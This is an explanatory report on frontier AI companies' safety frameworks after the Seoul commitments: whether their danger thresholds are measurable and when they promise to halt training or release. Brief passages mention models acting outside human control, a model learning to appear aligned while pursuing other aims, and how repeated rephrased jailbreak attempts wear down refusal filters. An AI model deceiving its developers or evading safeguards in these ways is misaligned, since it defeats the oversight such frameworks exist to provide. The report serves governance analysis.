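# Do AI companies' safety frameworks set measurable danger thresholds and commit to stopping?

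## What did AI companies promise in Seoul?

A frontier AI safety framework is a public document in which an AI company explains how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its most capable models. These risks typically include help with making a biological weapon, automated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and models acting outside human control. "Frontier" models are general-purpose models that match or surpass the most advanced ones of their day. METR, a research non-profit that studies the dangers of such models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and Anthropic issued the first one that September.

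At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This last promise, the Seoul pledge, is the strongest of the commitments, but it is voluntary.

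### The logic of a framework

Under the frameworks' basic if-then rule, if a model shows a danger sign at level X, the company must have safeguard Y in place or stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the full version of the rule. A company starts by setting a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. It can't measure a model's risk directly, so it chooses two measurable proxies, a key risk indicator for how dangerous the model is and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work.

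For example, a company might decide to accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack with more than a thousand deaths. Its analysts conclude that the danger begins once a model scores 80 per cent on a test of practical virology, and that above this score the safeguards must block 99.9 per cent of harmful requests. If a new model scores 83 per cent, the company has to show that its safeguards meet that standard. If they block only 97 per cent, it has to hold the model back until they improve. The scheme depends on an argument that these two thresholds keep the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards running) within the company's limit. Stelling and her co-authors, who did the work for the non-profit SaferAI, also want a safety margin in the thresholds, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly.

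Most real frameworks use words where this example uses figures. In Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological threats. OpenAI will not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the higher "Critical" level, which includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

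OpenAI's levels are capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. When a model crosses one, the company must add mitigations, which are safeguards such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, restricting access, or protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone who holds them run the model). The company must stop only if the mitigations fall short.

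### The wording of the pledge

The policy archive AGORA reproduces the commitments in full in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They have a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Paragraphs II to IV cover the thresholds and the pledge to stop.

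Paragraph II commits each company to set a threshold at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close a model has come to it. The company must also explain publicly how it chose the threshold and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It may base the threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. Whichever it uses, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A framework whose thresholds nobody can check therefore falls short of the commitment, although the signatories did not specify whether outsiders must be able to check them or only the company.

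In paragraph III, the companies promise to explain which mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds. They name two kinds: changes to the system's behaviour and robust security for unreleased model weights.

Under Paragraph IV, the companies will describe the processes they "intend to follow" when a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. Those processes must include a rule that they develop and deploy the model further only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep the risks below the threshold.

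Two phrases in that last sentence are ambiguous. "In the extreme" may mark the final step of a sequence, or it may limit the promise to exceptional cases. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), refers to "the most extreme circumstances", which suggests the second reading. "Cannot be applied" is also unclear, because a company that has no working safeguard today but expects to build one next year could argue that mitigations *can* be applied and keep training in the meantime. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist, understood the promise more strictly. In his comment for the same press release, he welcomed a commitment to halt dangerous models until the companies can make them safe. The looser reading works only if the final sentence is taken on its own, because the middle part of paragraph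 IV allows a company to proceed only when it judges residual risk acceptable, which means it has to wait for its safeguards.

### What the companies kept for themselves

The companies' text does not say who decides when a risk is "deemed intolerable". The natural reading, which the law firm Freshfields adopted, is that each company decides for itself. The signatories agreed to define their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but did not agree to seek those actors' approval. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that on the second day of the summit, 27 nations and the European Union set themselves the goal of developing shared risk thresholds. They planned to discuss these with companies before the French summit, but nothing in the companies' own text binds the companies to the result.

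Each company also judges its own mitigations, because the test in paragraph IV is what "they assess". The commitments name no body to rule on breaches and set no penalty for them. Paragraph VI concerns internal accountability. In paragraph VII, the companies promise public transparency unless the information would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial matters out of proportion to the benefit for society. They will share some of the withheld information with trusted actors. Under paragraph VIII, each company explains "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to the framework, so a company that involved none would keep this promise by saying so.

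The preamble also lets signatories revise their approaches, which "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons. There is a fair case for this, since the science of testing models was young in 2024. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised the emphasis on refining approaches as the science moved. Revisions have been frequent since. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, from 1.0 in September 2023 to the current 3.4. But a company can also raise a threshold as a model approaches it. The text's only check on that is the duty to give reasons, and Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

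Publicity is the remaining check on the companies. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Bengio thought regulation would have to accompany them, and lawmakers in the European Union and California have since written duties that resemble parts of the pledge. In May 2024 there was already some reason to doubt voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report on four developers that had agreed at the previous summit, at Bletchley Park, to open their systems to testing before deployment. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. When the magazine asked the responsible British ministry about mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements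 "speak for themselves".

### Four things a company could stop

The signatories did not define "develop" or "deploy". Together, the words cover at least four activities, and a company can halt one while continuing the others.

- **Training.** A halt at this stage keeps a dangerous model from coming into existence or from becoming more capable. It also leaves less for a thief to steal.
- **Internal deployment.** Staff may use a model for coding or research long before the public sees it, or without any release at all. Holding back the release removes the danger of misuse by customers, but not the danger of a model that acts outside control on the company's own computers.
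- **Public release.** The company may offer the model as a service on its own machines, or publish the weights for anyone to download.
- **Continued service.** If a danger comes to light after release, the company can restrict or withdraw a model that it hosts. It cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

"Develop" and "deploy" plainly cover training and release, but internal deployment could fall under either word, or a company could claim that it falls under neither. In paragraph V, the signatories promise to keep monitoring whether their mitigations are adequate, which suggests that the duty continues after launch, but they do not expressly promise to withdraw models already in service. The summit's hosts did not describe the scope consistently either. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, spoke of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models",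 which is narrower than what the companies had signed the day before. METR analyses halts to development and halts to deployment separately, and OpenAI's two levels illustrate the difference. A model at "High" may not be released without sufficient safeguards, but only "Critical" makes safeguards a condition of development, whether or not a release is planned.

### Who signed, and who published

The sixteen original signatories came from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. On 7 February 2025, days before the French summit, the British government added four names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to twenty. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) identified the new signatories as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

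An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents, includes eleven frameworks from around the deadline, one of them (xAI's) only a draft. Nvidia was among the companies still missing from that list, but it published its framework soon afterwards, and the March edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve.

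| Position | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Framework out around the February 2025 deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft) |
| Framework out soon afterwards | Nvidia |
| Related document, but no framework for severe risks across the company's models | IBM, Samsung |
| No published framework in the latest available counts | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) |

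METR still counted the same twelve companies in December 2025, and so did Stelling and her co-authors in their assessment. xAI replaced its draft with a final version in August 2025. SaferAI's count and a later edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* both show the six companies in the last row as missing. IBM and Samsung are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing governance practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones. METR lists neither among the twelve. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, never signed, and they have not published frameworks either.

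There is more recent evidence on two of the six, Z.ai and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which draws on material up to 3 June 2026, records that Z.ai has no published framework and recommends that Mistral publish a full one. Both companies' latest models are advanced enough that the pledge may still apply to them. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported that, by the company's own unverified figures, the model scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. It was well behind at turning such flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 per cent against 78.0. Mistral previewed its Large 4 model on 6 October and claimed the best cybersecurity results of any open model. The commitments define "frontier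 AI" as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and whether either model counts depends on how one reads that definition. A signatory whose model falls just short of it has no obligations for that model, but must still publish a framework.

Both companies did run checks before they let the public download these models. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Mistral said it was testing Large 4 with cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners and state authorities, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. By 29 October, Mistral's latest model was available for download, according to Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). A company's last chance to stop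 an open-weight model is before release. Without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell what test result would have led Z.ai or Mistral to withhold the weights.

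## Can anyone measure whether a threshold has been crossed?

A published threshold helps outsiders only if somebody can measure a model against it. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve published frameworks on each link of the chain described in the previous section: the risk tolerance, the key risk indicator (KRI), the key control indicator (KCI), and the argument that the KRI and KCI together keep residual risk within the tolerance. A company got 0 per cent if it did not mention the point and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. The median score for the whole chain was 17 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 28 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 5 per cent.

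The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion. In risk governance, which includes audits and board oversight, the ceiling is 75 per cent. For the chain it is 28 per cent, the lowest of the four areas they assessed. That figure is probably a little too low, since OpenAI reached 28 per cent alone and other companies beat it on several criteria. The researchers give 30 per cent in one passage. On either figure, a company could copy all of these best practices and still lack most of what the chain requires.

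These marks are one researcher's judgements about this part of the frameworks, and two others checked them. They predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework, published in February 2026, and the revisions that Meta and Google DeepMind published in April 2026. The best outside assessment of those newer texts is the Future of Life Institute's index, which draws on evidence up to June 2026.

### How much risk is too much?

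No company in the SaferAI study states its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. The companies that come closest give a figure for severity but describe probability only in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm but gives no figure for what is sufficient. xAI's severity threshold is much lower, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. It also gives no figure for probability, referring instead to a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of such an event, according to the Future of Life Institute.

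An attack that would kill 5,000 people amounts to 50 expected deaths a year if its annual probability is one in 100, but 0.005 if it is one in a million. If a framework doesn't say what probability is acceptable, a company could describe either risk as sufficiently minimized, and nobody could show from the text that it was wrong.

Other companies provide even less basis for measurement. Stelling and colleagues praised Meta for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud, but Meta attached no probabilities to them. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". It also declined to set any limit for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, because it considered its thresholds there exploratory. Nvidia has a formula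 that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but the researchers found no sign that Nvidia had connected it to any harm scenario. Almost every company scored zero for seeking outside advice on how much risk to accept.

When a company decides that its safeguards are good enough, it accepts the remaining risk, so it has a risk tolerance even if it never states one. Two of its analysts may agree on the odds of a disaster but disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, because they differ over which odds are acceptable. If the company hasn't written down its tolerance, outsiders can't tell whether a dispute was about the odds or about how much risk to accept, or whether the tolerance changes from one model to the next.

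### What the companies treat as danger signs

METR reported in December 2025 that nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds. The exceptions are those of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia. Few of the thresholds involve numbers, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative key risk indicators in the SaferAI study. The table compares six of the frameworks, using the latest version of each that reviewers have described.

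| Company and version | What marks the danger | Where figures appear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Version 2 (April 2025) | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Speed of AI progress, at the Critical level of self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked and critical capability levels, with earlier alert thresholds | None in the capability levels |
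| Meta, version 2 (April 2026) | Threat scenarios that could lead to a catastrophic outcome | Benchmark scores for two of three cyber outcomes, and some measures for loss of control |
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Capability thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research | Part of the working definition of automated research |
| xAI (August 2025) | Limits on how a model behaves once safeguards are in place | Biology and chemistry, and loss of control |
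| Microsoft (in METR's December 2025 edition) | Low, medium, high and critical levels | None |

**OpenAI** defines its thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. An evaluator would have to decide how many systems are "many" and which defences count as "reasonable".

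OpenAI comes closest to a numerical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it: an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists, and a model that brings about a generational improvement, like the step from o1 to o3, in one-fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024, and the faster pace must last for "several months".

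That pace is measurable if people agree on what counts as a generation. But the measurement comes late, and OpenAI calls it a "lagging indicator". If several months means three, a company working at that pace would have produced about three generations before it could confirm that it had crossed the threshold. The other sign would come sooner, but has no figure to measure it against. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, so these definitions may change.

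**Google DeepMind** relies on critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, introduced a level for manipulation. A model reaches this level if someone could misuse the model to "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, reasonably resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Google DeepMind has therefore adopted the kind of quantity that SaferAI's researchers want, but has not put a number on it.

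The company added tracked capability levels in April 2026 to catch risks that are significant but less extreme. It also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, to warn staff that a model may reach one before the next round of tests. The size of this safety margin is hard to judge because the company defines all of these levels in qualitative terms, according to the Future of Life Institute.

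**Meta** made the clearest move towards measurement in its April 2026 revision. For two of its three cyber outcomes, a model first takes a simpler set of tests. Meta rates the risk as moderate or lower if the model scores below a cut-off, and gives it a more complex set if it scores above, which helps to decide whether it counts as high-risk. The third cyber outcome has a testing process but no specific threshold. Meta uses a similar two-step procedure for loss of control, where a model must reach a capability checkpoint before Meta tests it on realistic, complex tasks. Meta discloses no cut-off for chemistry and biology. It promises a mix of automated tests, expert attacks on the model and studies with people, and wants more outside researchers to work on the problem.

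**Anthropic** has thresholds for help with known and novel weapons, for a model's opportunities to commit serious sabotage, and for automated research in key fields. A separate compliance document has qualitative tiers for cyberattacks and manipulation. The Future of Life Institute found that in version 3.2 of the framework, only the research threshold had a working definition that combined qualitative and quantitative conditions. Anthropic is now on version 3.4. The institute's main advice on thresholds was to replace the qualitative ones with quantitative ones tied to risk.

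The smaller developers mostly describe a person whom the model would make dangerous. G42 describes someone with only introductory biology experience who could develop a biological weapon with the model's help. Magic describes a non-expert who could make a viable pandemic agent, but offers this as an illustration and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models. Amazon's general definition refers to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", which leaves most of the judgment about what qualifies to whoever applies it.

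### Two readings of "meaningful uplift"

"Uplift" is the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. The biological thresholds that METR collected depend heavily on this word or a similar one. Microsoft rates a model High if it gives "meaningful uplift" to someone with, for example, a science or engineering education who wants to make a known weapon. OpenAI refers to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" for novices. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds.

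Suppose a company runs a trial to find out whether its model has crossed a threshold. It recruits 80 volunteers with basic laboratory training and asks them to complete a harmless task that resembles one step in making a weapon. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. In the first group 4 of 40 succeed, and in the second 10 of 40.

One evaluator concludes that the uplift is meaningful, because the success rate is two and a half times as high, up from 10 to 25 per cent. Another concludes that it is not, because three-quarters of the people who had the model still failed, and the groups are so small that chance might explain the difference (the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about −1 to +31 percentage points). A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would narrow the interval to roughly 10 to 20 points, making chance an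 unlikely explanation. The two evaluators could still honestly disagree, because they have no definition of "meaningful".

A stated tolerance would help to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The example in the previous section set the limit at a one-in-10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack with more than a thousand deaths. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt such an attack, that each has a one-in-10,000 chance of success without the model, and that the model multiplies this chance by 2.5. The yearly chance of a successful attack then rises from about 1 in 1,000 to 2.5 in 1,000. The increase of 1.5 in 1,000 is fifteen times the tolerance, so the model has crossed the threshold. If only one group tries every two years, the increase is 0.75 in 10,000, which is within the tolerance.

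The trial result is the same in both cases, but the number of people who want to do harm differs, and a company has to look outside its own laboratory to estimate that number. Few companies commit to doing so. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring risk factors beyond the model itself. Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50 per cent.

The companies also disagree about the baseline. OpenAI measures assistance against the tools that people had in 2021, and Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI. Both baselines stay fixed as models improve. Microsoft names no baseline in its definitions of the High and Critical levels, and its Low level covers answers that are "already publicly available". As companies release more capable models, the amount of dangerous information that is publicly available grows, so a model that would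 once have ranked higher could count as Low.

### How strong must the safeguards be?

Companies' most developed KCIs are for the security of model weights. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each of its thresholds, using a scale from the think tank RAND. Version 3.1 of its framework recommends at least the second level for a model that can help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It recommends the third for a model that can accelerate AI research and the fourth for one that can automate it. Stelling and colleagues gave the company 50 per cent for quantitative security targets, and only one other company scored above zero.

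The Future of Life Institute points out that Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals and principles but not the concrete measures that RAND lists under each security level. An auditor therefore couldn't simply check the company against RAND's list. SaferAI gave G42 the highest mark for security targets stated in words, 90 per cent, but had helped to write G42's framework. OpenAI scored lowest, with 10 per cent, because it didn't state what level of protection would suffice.

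Safeguards against misuse have no comparable scale. No company scored above 10 per cent for quantitative safeguard targets, such as a maximum success rate for "jailbreaks", the tricks users employ to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI scored 75 per cent for its targets in words. It wants models that resist jailbreaks, monitors that catch malicious users before they do unacceptable harm, and restrictions on who gets access. It also commits to choosing a way to measure each safeguard's efficacy and "an efficacy threshold". So OpenAI does intend to have numbers, or something like them, but it doesn't publish them in the framework.

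OpenAI has since described its procedure in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before release. At each stage, staff judge whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The extra reviews make it harder for a weak safeguard to go unnoticed, but an outsider can't check the staff's judgement without knowing the standard for sufficiency.

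The gap is wider for loss of control. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero on targets for what SaferAI calls assurance processes, which provide positive evidence that a model is safe. OpenAI scored highest, at 50 per cent, for listing desirable properties, such as a model being unable to carry out harmful tasks on its own. Stelling and colleagues objected that these properties describe good behaviour but are not measurable targets.

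A target is of little use without an argument that meeting it keeps risk within the tolerance. Suppose that a filter blocks 99 per cent of harmful requests, and a determined attacker rephrases each blocked request and tries again. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. With a filter that blocks 99.9 per cent, the chance is still nearly 10 per cent. Whether either filter is good enough depends on how many attackers there are, how often they can try before the company bans them, and how useful a single answer is to them.

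No company makes that argument in full, and nine of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for it. Google DeepMind again came first, with 50 per cent, because it gives reasons for matching particular security levels to particular threats. It argues, for example, that someone who stole a model able to speed up AI research could use it to build even more powerful ones. That is a reason for strong security, but it doesn't show that RAND's third level is strong enough and its second too weak.

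### What xAI's limits measure

xAI has more numbers in its framework than most companies, but reviewers appear to contradict each other about them. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not. (They add that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, performed well enough on cyber tests to exceed the draft's thresholds.) The Future of Life Institute, which examined the same August version, reports quantitative thresholds for biology and chemistry and for loss of control.

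Both can be right, because they describe different measurements. xAI dropped its thresholds for what a model is capable of, but kept limits on residual risk, meaning what a model does with its safeguards running. xAI also names several tests of dangerous capability, but sets no pass mark for them and says only that it plans to add more thresholds.

The limit for biology and chemistry can be measured. xAI tests its models on a set of benign and restricted questions it developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. As an invented example, suppose the set includes 1,000 restricted questions and a model may answer no more than 2 per cent of them. A new model that answers 15, or 1.5 per cent, would pass. Anyone with access to the questions could repeat the test and get much the same result.

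The score does not measure how dangerous the answers are. The 15 answers might repeat textbook chemistry, or they might solve the hardest steps in growing a pathogen. A mediocre model and an expert one could receive the same score, although the expert's answers would be far more dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI does not tie its limits to any particular threat scenario. xAI also does not explain which safeguard it would add or strengthen if a model answered 30 questions and failed. SaferAI's researchers singled out xAI's five-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon as the best in the industry, but xAI has not connected those steps to the test.

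This may also explain why Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10 per cent for numerical safeguard targets, although xAI's limit looks like one. Their scheme ties each safeguard target to a danger level, so a more capable model has to meet a stricter target. xAI does not tie its limit to any danger level.

### When models outgrow the tests

Even a well-defined threshold needs a test that is hard enough. The Future of Life Institute notes that models had increasingly "saturated" the standard benchmarks by the first half of 2026. This means their scores are so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. A saturated test can only help rule a capability out. If a model does badly on written questions about virology, and nobody has limited its performance, it probably can't guide a novice through the laboratory work. But a model that answers 98 per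 cent correctly might be able to, or might only know the literature, so the company needs other evidence.

OpenAI begins with automated tests, for which it sets "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability level. If OpenAI needs more evidence, it can order what it calls deep dives, such as attacks on the model by human experts, biology laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders. The determination of whether the model has reached the level reflects both these scores and what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

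OpenAI has good reasons to use judgement here, since a test may contain faults and a model may perform worse in a test than it would for a skilled user. OpenAI accounts for the second problem by treating each result as a lower bound on what the model can do. But the company can also use judgement to explain away an inconvenient score. The best protection against that would be a public list showing which score on which test indicates High or Critical. The Future of Life Institute found no such clear mapping in the framework.

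A company's own staff will probably help judge whether a model has crossed a threshold for research automation. OpenAI defines its High level by comparing a model to a capable assistant for every researcher, and the researchers themselves are best placed to judge whether that comparison holds. xAI has said that it may survey employees about important future developments in AI. Such surveys draw on knowledge that no benchmark captures, but the employees have a stake in the company whose progress they are judging, and outsiders cannot repeat the surveys.

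A company that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold may decide to act as though it has. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on internal tests over the previous few days and on expert assessments, but gives no scores. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that by 1 September, after further tests, the company had decided that Astra did meet the threshold.

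"Cannot rule out" is a sensible rule for a saturated test because it puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe. But it differs from OpenAI's definition of Critical, which is based on what a model can do. Under that definition, a company that lacks proof could just as well conclude that the model falls short. Since how a company treats doubt can decide the outcome, a framework meant for outsiders to check would have to fix that in advance, along with how much evidence is enough to remove the doubt.

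### Would numbers be false precision?

Companies have a serious defence for their vague wording. In a passage that METR quotes, Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing. Nobody has good data on how often people try to build biological weapons, or on how much a chatbot would help them. A company that announced a risk tolerance of one in 10,000 might be inventing the figure. Worse, it might then focus on meeting that figure and neglect dangers the estimate left out.

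Stelling and colleagues concede part of this. They suggest that companies score poorly on governance for not adopting methods that banks and airlines already use, whereas the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. They also admit that they gave marks for having a threshold, regardless of its quality. A company could score well with a precise number set too high to detect any danger.

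They reply that undefined terms make a commitment impossible to check. If a company promises to act on "severe" risks but never defines the word, outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise or quietly changed its mind. Giving a figure, even a poor one, exposes the assumptions behind it. Engineers' first estimates of the probability of accidents at nuclear power stations were rough, but making them forced the engineers to set out how an accident might unfold, and critics could then correct their work. Arguing that the science is immature can also lead a company to drop a subject altogether. Cohere excluded the risk that models act autonomously or copy themselves, partly on the grounds that studies of it lacked mature methods.

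The defence fits the risk tolerance, and the argument that safeguards keep risk within it, because both depend on rare events and on the behaviour of people whom no company can observe. It is much weaker for test scores and safeguards, because a company can count how many virology questions a model answers correctly and how many jailbreaks succeed. OpenAI already plans to set a threshold for each, and it could publish the pass mark while keeping the questions secret. Meta's cut-offs for cyber tests and Google DeepMind's security levels suggest that other companies could do something similar today.

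A threshold can be measurable without including a number. One of Meta's scenarios is the fully automated takeover of a corporate network that has up-to-date software and strong login protection. A company could build such a network and test whether the model can take it over without human help. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI takes the same view. It requires signatories to set risk tiers that "are measurable", but allows them to define the tiers by capability. At least one tier must be one that the model has not yet reached.

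OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have recently argued that the whole industry should agree on capability thresholds and show that safeguards are sufficient before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, a statistic for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain, on average, as a choice between eight equally likely words.

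Perplexity is exact, and a model can't easily saturate it, but it has no direct connection with harm, the same weakness that reviewers found in xAI's limits. A model that predicts text slightly better may or may not have become able to help a novice make a weapon, so OpenAI would have to rely mainly on the other evaluations it wants to use alongside perplexity. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, adds that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI has published its own models' progress on the measure, but the values come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

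## What do the frameworks say the company will stop, and when?

Under the if-then rule, a company must halt deployment or development if its safeguards are too weak for what its model can do. Companies set out this step in a halt clause. METR compared the clauses in December 2025 and found that nine of the twelve frameworks have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have both. Amazon, Naver and xAI have conditions only for deployment, Magic and Nvidia have them only for development, and Cohere has neither.

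Holding back a release does not address dangers that arise during training. METR points out that a model may learn to appear aligned with its developers' aims while pursuing different ones, and that the developers may be able to detect and correct this only during training.

The counts are a poor guide to how strong each clause is. Nvidia is on the development list because its framework mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Magic is not on the deployment list, although its framework requires mitigations before the company makes a dangerous model widely available. The table shows the clauses as they stood in METR's comparison, when Google DeepMind's framework was at version 3.0. Google DeepMind and Meta have since published revisions. The table omits Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not.

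| Company | Trigger | What stops | Who decides | What allows a restart | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model reaches High | Release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | "do not deploy" |
| OpenAI | Model reaches Critical | Further development | As above | "Specified" safeguards that would meet the Critical standard | "halt" |
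| Google DeepMind | Model reaches a critical capability level | Release; also large-scale internal use, for levels on AI research | "Appropriate governance function" | Adequate safety case | "only after" |
| Meta | High: significant help towards a threat scenario | Release | Company leaders | Risk reduced to moderate | "do not release" |
| Meta | Critical: model would "uniquely enable" a scenario | Development | Company leaders | Adequate mitigations, or proof of another barrier | "stop" |
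| Microsoft | Any risk it "cannot sufficiently mitigate" | Development and deployment | General corporate governance | Mitigation practices catch up | "will pause" |
| Amazon | Model crosses a threshold and safeguards fail | Release | Senior leadership receives the results | Additional safeguards in place | "will not deploy" |
| G42 | Required level of misuse safeguards missed | Unrestricted deployment | Frontier AI Governance Board | Level achieved | "must be restricted" |
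| G42 | Required level of security missed | Further capabilities development | As above | Level achieved | "must be paused" |
| xAI | Model exceeds a limit on restricted or dishonest answers | Deployment | Designated risk owners | Score within the limit | "risk acceptance criteria" |
| Magic | Coding score passes 50 per cent before danger tests are ready | Development | Internal team runs the tests | Tests ready | "will halt" |
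| Naver | Safeguards not proven effective | Release | Board or its risk committee | Safeguards proven effective | "should" |
| Nvidia | "When necessary" | Development | Risk management teams | None stated with the clause | "mechanisms to pause" |
| Cohere | No halt clause | – | – | – | – |

### One dangerous model under eleven frameworks

Suppose that halfway through training, a company's testers find that a new model can break into reasonably well-defended corporate networks without human help, and the company's safeguards against misuse fail testing. The company's published framework determines what it must do next.

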